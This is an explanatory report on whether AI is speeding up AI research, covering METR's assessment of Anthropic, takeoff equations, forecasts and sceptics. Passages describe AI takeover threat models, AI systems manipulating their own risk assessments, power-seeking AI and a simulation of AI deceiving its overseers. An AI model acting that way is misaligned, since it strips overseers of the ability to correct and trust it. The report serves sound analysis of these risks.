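The main public measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

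Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It was less sure how far the result applied to messier, real-world work, and warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were running out of difficult tasks.

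METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life." Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

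These results surprised some well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Within weeks, Anthropic's published estimates had risen from at least 1.5 to about 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9 when it included more of the company's internal models.

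On the same day, METR published a separate judgment on the August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning. A developer can cross it while its current models are still fairly safe, as long as it uses the warning to prepare for the next ones.

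### Twice as fast as what?

By early November, there were several different judgments about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that it had not, though it privately thought it might have. It then told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had met it by July. Cotra, who hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met it.

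Some of this disagreement is about standards of proof. METR's confidence interval, read as a rough probability distribution, implies about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. That would easily be enough to treat the threshold as crossed under a rule-out standard, but not under a rule-in standard that requires better than even odds.

The investor statement is weak evidence either way. A company that sells shares has a legal reason to warn buyers about anything that might happen, and a commercial reason to suggest that its technology is improving quickly.

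The baseline causes more trouble, because the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would make the recent improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the lead of Anthropic's models look too small.

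In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested another explanation. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's pace didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. The same training method may have reached Anthropic later. In that case, Anthropic's recent pace would be twice its own earlier pace, but not twice the leading developer's.

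Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear which comparison matters. It refers to "the pace of AI progress," which suggests the whole field, but also to the fastest extended progress "we've observed," which could mean Anthropic's own or anyone's. If OpenAI's pace after 2024 counts as progress without much help from AI, Anthropic is probably still short of a doubling.

Anthropic's Mythos models were a large improvement on their predecessors, but a single jump can look like a lasting change in the rate of progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, which fitted the data quite well. METR's assessment had already made it unlikely that there was only a jump.

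The strictest reading compares Anthropic's pace of progress with what it would have been without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI added 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach nearly 2.7 times the old one to be double what it would have been without AI.

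| Comparison | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025, against the previous 19 months | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| A jump at Mythos and a steeper trend afterwards | 1.63 |
| Anthropic's pace without AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase | About 1.6 |

Most of the central estimates are below two, so Cotra's conclusion seems a little too confident if based on the measurements alone. But the threshold is also met if Anthropic *expects* a doubling, and the absence of obvious bottlenecks makes that expectation reasonable. METR's verdict of "plausible" is the best supported, and for some purposes it is enough. The clearest consequence of crossing the threshold is that Anthropic must obtain a full outside review if its Risk Report is heavily redacted. A review is much less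 disruptive than a halt, so Anthropic has little reason to wait until it is sure it has crossed the threshold.

A better threshold would specify the index, the models, the baseline period and how to treat sudden jumps. Anthropic could also recalculate the result with a few alternative choices and commit to a response if the results differed. But a more precise threshold may correspond less closely to the danger, especially once the models have completed most of the index's tasks.

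### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR's 80% is a judgment that depends on what counts as a separate cause. In research, people think of ideas and use computing power to test them. If AI helps researchers produce three times as many ideas, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Anyone making the estimate must then decide whether to attribute the progress made with that extra computing power to AI.

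Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it should count separately, and that AI's share then falls below 50%. The argument uses a model by Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If AI triples effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples its research computing power, progress becomes three times as fast. The extra computing power caused much of the gain, but it was worth buying only because AI had given the company more to test.

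METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power developers use to train final models, which is separate from the computing power they use for experiments. Tadepalli points out that if much of the acceleration depends on experiments, a government could slow it by limiting computing power for research.

It matters less for Anthropic's attribution test, which requires only that the doubling is plausibly and "substantially" due to automation, so a share of 45% might well qualify. But on the strict comparison with progress without AI, reducing the share from 80% to 50% would lower the acceleration due to AI from about 1.6 to 1.3.

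If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, AI's share of the speed-up could be even smaller. A new training method introduced late should raise the pace once and then leave it fairly steady, whereas research automation should keep raising it as the models improve. Another year of data would help distinguish the two explanations, but the early warning would be a year old by then. METR may already have better evidence on the cause, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up.

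### Evidence the public couldn't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of METR's best evidence, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose the redactions and list in general terms what they covered. It conceded that outsiders must therefore take more on trust than is ideal.

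The hidden evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations," and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That is a fair inference from METR's account, but outsiders can't check it.

METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. These limits don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong, but an assessor that needs a company's permission to see data can't apply as much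 pressure as one with a legal right to see it.

Anthropic was privately unsure whether it had crossed the threshold that could have made a full outside review compulsory, and the trust that can also request one had not done so when the August report came out. METR's later review was valuable, but it covered only the section on automated research and appeared almost three months after the report. At the pace METR reported that month, time horizons would have grown by about 70% in the meantime.

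Anthropic warns in its policy that, by the time models reach this threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the results. It therefore recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for any analysis of threats from the models themselves. Outside assessors face this problem too, as METR used AI to analyse Anthropic's data. They could address it by checking important results by hand or repeating the analysis with another developer's model.

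Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then see the full assessment, and if they kept it confidential, Anthropic would not have to reveal it to its competitors.

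## What do takeoff models predict, and how far can they be tested?

METR's figure of 1.9 describes how fast one company's models improved over one year. A regulator also needs to know whether the pace will keep rising, level off or fall. Researchers use takeoff models to try to answer this, with equations for how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next one.

### The standard model

Most recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given capability. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let L be the amount of research effort. Then

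growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort rises to make up for it.

With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all the research and the stock of computing power is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. This is usually stated as a ratio, r = λ/β, with a threshold of 1.

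Small differences in r lead to very different growth in A over time. In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. With r = 1.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. Ten doublings raise it fourfold, so the eleventh takes 3 months. With r = 0.8, the growth rate falls by the same factor each time, and the eleventh doubling takes 48 months.

| r | First doubling | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling | All eleven |
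|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 24 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 11 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 years |

The ratio determines whether growth speeds up, but the size of the change depends on λ − β. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.5, r would still be 1.2, but the eleventh doubling would take 6 months instead of 3.

When r is above 1, the equation predicts that A will reach infinity on a definite date, less than eight years away in this example. Nobody expects that to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the generation time, meaning the time AI takes to build its successor and put it to work, would have to shrink towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, progress could become extremely fast, but its speed would stay finite. Growth can also be faster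 than exponential without ever reaching infinity. So the standard equation can describe how a takeoff begins, but not where it would end.

### Estimates of r

If software has improved at a constant rate, researchers can estimate r without measuring λ and β separately. A constant growth rate means that L^λ × A^(−β) stays constant, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of software. The ratio r = λ/β is therefore the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

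Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure effort as a mix of staff, computing power for experiments and AI labour, weighted by how much companies spend on each. They assume that software efficiency and effort have both tripled every year, which gives an r of exactly 1.

The same formula gives different results with other published figures. Estimates of staff growth at the leading companies range from twofold to threefold a year, and estimates of software progress vary even more. The table shows the results for several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.

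| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1 | 1.58 |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.14 | 1.81 |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | 3.32 |

These estimates are too imprecise to show whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. If effort triples each year, software improves 2.4-fold a year at the lower value and 3.7-fold at the higher, and the published estimates range well beyond both. Since 2024, developers have also disclosed little about the computing power behind their models, so the recent figures are the least certain.

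The estimate of how fast effort is growing could also be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same rate of software progress implies a lower r.

The method also requires steady progress. The acceleration that METR measured violates this assumption, so the cleanest estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research.

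### Experiments need computing power

A major complication for the standard model is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that total effort is the square root of the product of labour and experimental computing power. If the number of AI researchers quadruples while computing power stays the same, effort only doubles. For growth to speed up, r then has to exceed 2 instead of 1. Only the highest estimate of software progress in the table above would meet this condition.

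The bottleneck could also be stricter. If a team spends four weeks of a ten-week project waiting for experiments to finish, even instant thinking can't make the project more than 2.5 times as fast. But better researchers may need fewer experiments because they choose them well. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two ways of fitting the data gave conflicting answers.

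Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that labour has already roughly doubled the pace without computing power becoming a bottleneck, which rules out the strongest bottleneck views held by some economists. But a bottleneck could still appear later, and Davidson considers this the most plausible version of the bottleneck view. In the ten-week example, a company that had sped up 1.9 times would be close to its limit and might not know it.

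Some new algorithms help only in very large models. One study found that pretraining methods had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If companies stopped increasing the computing power they use for training, part of their software progress might stop too.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI has to become more capable and also need less compute per task. A more capable model can take over more kinds of research, but each task still occupies chips, so without efficiency gains the developer spreads the same chips over more tasks. Efficiency gains let those chips run more AI researchers. If only efficiency improves, though, people still limit progress on whatever AI can't do.

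A company can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in a larger version of their model, where it could sustain an acceleration that software alone couldn't. They expect it to work more slowly, since earning the money and building the data centres takes time.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues first published their paper in July 2026 and revised it in September. Its central calculation follows one improvement around the loop. Better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better software. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three steps:

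G = r × (effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of software).

If G is above 1, progress can keep accelerating even if staff and computing power stop growing. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and doubling software efficiency is estimated to add about 4.5 points. If r is 1, research effort would have to roughly double over those 4.5 points, or grow by about 15% per point.

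Nobody has measured the true figure. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start, studies hadn't clearly shown any uplift for engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Fourfold over 16 points is about 9% per point. That is below 15%, even though the staff's figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

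Whitfill and Cunningham of METR were cautious about this result. In a note on the paper, METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fade, find none of the evidence for them overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

A loop with G below 1 still speeds up progress. If G is 0.5, a 1% gain in software leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, the total is 1/(1 − G) times the original gain. A loop with G of 0.5 would therefore double the long-run pace of software progress without causing runaway growth.

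The 9% figure implies a G of just under 0.6, which would make software progress about 2.4 times as fast. If software and training compute normally contribute equally to progress, and training compute keeps growing as before, overall progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to what METR's figures imply AI has added at Anthropic. We would therefore expect roughly a doubled pace from a loop that is strong but can't sustain itself. The inputs are rough and the match may be a coincidence, but it means the observed acceleration doesn't by itself show that a takeoff has begun.

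### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra used METR's assessment to work out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's individual researchers. The derivation requires four assumptions, the first of which is that AI has roughly doubled overall progress.

Cotra assumes that training compute is growing no faster than before, so software has to provide all of the extra progress. For the overall rate of progress to double, software must improve three times as fast if it normally provides half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it normally provides two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

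The next assumption is that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, and that only labour has increased. Labour must then rise by the square of the factor by which software progress speeds up, or between four and nine times.

Finally, Cotra assumes that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Companies can't hire people much faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's best guess is that after several months, AI must be speeding up researchers about tenfold, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. This would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which would help more than giving them ten assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done.

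The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. The range of four to nine assumes that labour counts for half of research effort; it would fall to about three to five if labour counted for two-thirds, and rise to 8 to 27 if it counted for one-third. If AI has made overall progress only 1.6 times as fast, the stricter reading of METR's figures, the same steps give about fivefold before the last adjustment. The labour boost could be smaller still if Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli argues.

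Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold uplift, which agrees surprisingly well with the derivation. But this is weak support, because METR's trials showed how badly people judge their own speed-up. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa made a more cautious estimate from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that this plausibly put the uplift from coding agents alone above twofold, according to METR's *Notes*.

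Cotra then writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. That step requires a loop strength above 1, which the earlier steps don't establish. The staff reports could help establish it if they were reliable. A rise from fourfold to 12-fold would meet the 15% threshold if it happened over about seven index points or fewer. If labour is only half of research effort, the rise would have to happen within about three and a half points.

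### How earlier models have fared

Davidson published one of the first detailed takeoff models in 2023. It predicted a median of 2.9 years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with an 80% confidence interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to a summary in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. No agreed test exists for when AI passed 20%. If it happened in early 2025, the median would put full automation at about the end of 2027, and the interval would extend to 2037. The interval is so wide that nothing that has happened so far could have contradicted the forecast.

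Davidson has nevertheless changed his mind about the inputs. After METR's assessment, he concluded that AI is much closer to automating AI research than he had realised. He also became more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, but only moderately, because of his doubts about computing power. In a revised version of the post, he added that his conclusion about automation depends on taking METR's findings at face value.

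In the best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. They later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. They estimated when AI would automate coding by extending the trend in METR's time horizons.

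The blogger titotal published a long critique of this timelines model in 2025, objecting mainly to the shape of one of its curves. In that curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite after five years, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. Most of the prediction therefore comes from the choice of curve rather than the measurements, and titotal thought the forecasters had given little reason for choosing that curve.

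The forecasters have since accepted much of this. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method "has huge weaknesses." They said it was unclear how long a horizon an AI would need to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about how sharply the trend should curve, which could change the forecast enormously. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on revenue.

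Their forecasts have moved in both directions. In the table, an automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose for research over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date | Forecast or finding |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year, with later medians |
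| February 2026 | Measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace (revised to about 75% in July) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

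The February entry, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), is the closest to a real test. Most of the numerical predictions in the AI 2027 scenario came true more slowly than expected.

The April change shows how much still depends on judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) included new data and a faster doubling time, but Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. With horizons doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months. In February, Kwa had built a simpler model on the same foundations, with eight parameters, which predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032.

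The November forecast rests largely on METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the original scenario did not reach until five months later. Yet in July, measured capabilities were still behind the scenario. If both findings are right, the scenario overestimated how fast capabilities would improve and underestimated how much a given level of capability would speed up research. These errors could cancel out and leave the scenario's dates nearly correct, but that would be weak support for the model.

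### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano, who advised METR on the original if-then commitments, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview he gave as a private citizen, he estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

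Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that people make today. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him explaining that anyone who wanted to stop these systems would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

The one-in-three figure rests on the same feedback loop as the other models. Christiano's main short-term worry, as quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that automation will bring "rapid increases in the quality and quantity of labor" in AI research. The case for takeover risk needs further premises. Christiano thinks that companies can't yet protect their models from theft, that they may not notice in their risk assessments when something goes wrong, and that no current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence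 under control. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can secure them. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now."

The 10% and one-third figures have different conditions, so dividing them doesn't give a reliable 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives. The 10% allows for the possibility that developers slow down, and Christiano puts the risk significantly higher if they don't.

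Some of these claims are easier to check than the forecast. For example, an outside team can test today whether it can steal a model. But if superintelligence hasn't been developed by November 2027, that will be only mild evidence against Christiano, because he thought this was the more likely outcome.

### The sceptics' case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

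Naam argues that companies have kept up the pace of AI progress by increasing their staff and computing power exponentially, because each advance is harder than the last. They can't keep tripling both every year, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive figures for AI's output, and that there was no sign of runaway acceleration in September.

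METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, makes Naam's estimate look too pessimistic. A loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself has a G of 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up software progress by only 11–25% in the long run. METR's figures imply a much larger speedup if AI caused most of the acceleration. Naam could answer that a sudden jump in AI's usefulness can push the pace well above its long-run level for a while, or that a late change in training methods explains much of the rise, as nostalgebraist has suggested. Naam's broader conclusion, that the loop cannot sustain itself, has held up better than the estimate. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the answer.

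A related worry is that AI makes only the easy discoveries. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The robot clears them quickly, then contributes less unless someone builds a taller one. A company watching the first few weeks could mistake the early gains for a lasting acceleration.

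Salvaggio instead objects that much of AI's recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Every loop of self-improvement needs a signal to replace human judgment, and nobody has a good one for open-ended research. Salvaggio also expects AI systems doing research to converge on the same ideas, since they would be copies of one model. He compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where repetition produces noise instead of progress.

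The best reply, from Cunningham and colleagues' paper, is that the loop requires AI to be good at improving AI, and much of that work is easy to check. A developer can see at once whether new training code runs faster, or whether a model reaches the same score with less computing power. Software efficiency could therefore accelerate while AI remained poor at other things. Anthropic has also reported some progress on research judgment. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's models from the year before. Developers could reduce the convergence Salvaggio describes by using several different models.

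Even so, Salvaggio's objection may limit how far the loop can go. Suppose the cost of training comes equally from two processes, and AI can improve only one. Making that process a thousand times cheaper would only about halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which looks like a takeoff until the process AI can't improve makes up most of the cost. Other improvements have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

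Salvaggio's examples also come from models that existed by mid-2026. The agents' failures at open-ended research fit METR's finding that judgment is improving more slowly than coding. These failures are evidence against a takeoff driven by those models, but they don't show how long the weakness will last.

### What can be tested before a takeoff

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) ask which measurable conditions would allow runaway growth and which would rule it out. Companies could already measure several of the relevant quantities. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the growth rate of their software efficiency, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. With these figures, outsiders could estimate r much more precisely, at least for the years before AI took over much of the work.

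A company could test the effect of computing power by randomly giving some research teams more staff or AI labour and others more computing power, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which managers estimate how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would have the usual weaknesses of self-reports, but managers should be able to tell if a lack of computing power is severely limiting their teams.

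A trial could also measure how much one more index point adds to research by randomly assigning researchers either the current model or its predecessor. Everyone would have AI, so the trial would avoid the difficulty of finding people willing to work without it. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per point was approaching 15%.

It is much harder to confirm that the loop has passed the threshold. In the standard example, after one doubling of A, the growth rate is 15% higher if r is 1.2 and 13% lower if r is 0.8. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is far too wide to detect that difference. After three doublings, the growth rate would be 1.5 times the original in the first case and two-thirds of it in the second, which a careful observer could probably tell apart. But software would by then be eight times as efficient. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling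 took two months, an observer would wait a little over five months for this evidence, and the next three doublings would take about three and a half months.

Advance measurements also can't show whether the strengths of the three steps will stay the same at levels nobody has reached. Computing power might become a bottleneck only when research is five times as fast, and an algorithm may be close to an unknown ceiling. Developers could learn something from a contained trial in which AI agents repeatedly improve a small model with a fixed number of chips, watching whether the gains grow or shrink. But software has improved faster at large scale than at small scale, so gains that shrink in a small model might still accelerate in a large one.

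## Can a credible takeoff model be required before acting?

Researchers have published takeoff models, but nobody can confirm their most important prediction until a takeoff is well under way. A government could still refuse to act until it sees a model it finds credible. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar demand in 2023, and people have debated it since.

### Cowen's challenge

In an essay first published on his blog, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, just as nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also warned that people who keep arguing about the future tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than how a future society would hold together.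 He concluded that America should "take the plunge", because the old stability was ending anyway and waiting might let China take the lead.

Cowen asked for a model in May on the podcast EconTalk, not in the essay. According to excerpts in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. As far as he could tell, nobody had built one in 20 years of serious discussion. With Covid and climate change, he said, anyone could look at a model, decide whether they liked it, and compare it with data. "Show us your models," he said. The episode's description, which Cowen reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), adds that people worried about AI are too willing to empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

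There are good reasons for this demand. An explicit model lets readers find the exact step they reject, whereas a long essay may leave them with only a vague sense of alarm. A model can also show that an alarming process is harmless. For example, a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a computer, can repeatedly compile itself into a faster version, but this kind of self-improvement soon runs out of useful changes to make. Without equations, it is hard to discuss whether AI research will also run out of useful changes.

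In June 2025, after titotal criticised the AI 2027 timelines model, Cowen declared himself vindicated. His Marginal Revolution post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) quotes titotal's finding that a simple three-parameter curve matched the past equally well but gave drastically different predictions. Cowen wrote that he had been saying for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling."

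The episode supports him on modelling, since titotal could find the faults only because the forecasters had published their assumptions. It supports traditional peer review less strongly, because a blogger reviewed the forecast in public within about two months. Still, a good referee might have caught the faults before the forecast became famous.

### What counts as a model?

People in this dispute use "model" in at least three senses. The first is a mechanism written as equations, which describe causes, such as the effect of research effort on software, and what follows from them. The second is a statistical model, a curve fitted to past data and extended, which may not explain why the data follow that curve. The third is an explicit argument for a claim, broken into steps with a probability assigned to each.

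All three existed when Cowen spoke. Davidson's takeoff model was a mechanism with equations. The researcher David Roodman had fitted a growth curve to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BC, and the curve went to infinity around the middle of this century. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had divided the case for an AI catastrophe into six steps, each with a probability that assumed the steps before it:

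| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI able to plan and act at a high level becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Versions that don't seek power are much harder to build than versions that do | 40% |
| Some versions seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

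Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%.

Cowen's critics listed work of this kind and asked why he hadn't counted it. His defenders could answer that none of it did everything he had asked for. Anyone could compare the growth models with data, but they predicted only a transformed economy, and Cowen wanted to know how the world was supposed to end. Carlsmith's argument did address that, but there is no record to test its 40% chance that humanity permanently loses control.

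Readers of the challenge disagreed about whether more mathematics would help. One doubted that Cowen would like Carlsmith's argument, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a single route to disaster and so could understate the risk if there are other routes. Another thought that any model built at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge." A third had built a small simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned, then rapidly become less aligned once they can deceive people better than people can oversee them. This reader said Cowen agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence."

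That was a fair verdict on the simulation, but it means equations alone would not have satisfied him. He wanted a mechanism that had also passed tests against data.

Economists have since built formal models of related questions. Marginal Revolution's *Is there now a better trend in youth mental health?*, which covers AI despite its title, praised one by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues as "sober, reasoned, scientific." That model takes possible paths of AI capabilities as inputs and estimates their effects on productivity and jobs between 2026 and 2030. A government can't use it to predict which path AI will take. A paper by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, discussed in Faster, Please!, brings human extinction into the economics of growth. Such work can show how much a given risk of extinction should matter, but someone still has to estimate the risk.

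A takeoff is an easier subject than extinction, and a government that asks for an explicit takeoff model can have one today.

### Is ignorance a reason to go ahead?

The best-known reply to Cowen's essay is *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who later helped write AI 2027. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, but that uncertainty would be no reason to relax.

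Alexander looked for a better argument in the essay and considered three. One is that extinction may have a low base rate, so it would take strong evidence to make it likely. But the base rate depends on the comparison. About a hundred major inventions since agriculture have not wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but Alexander also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species arose from our ancestors and wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.

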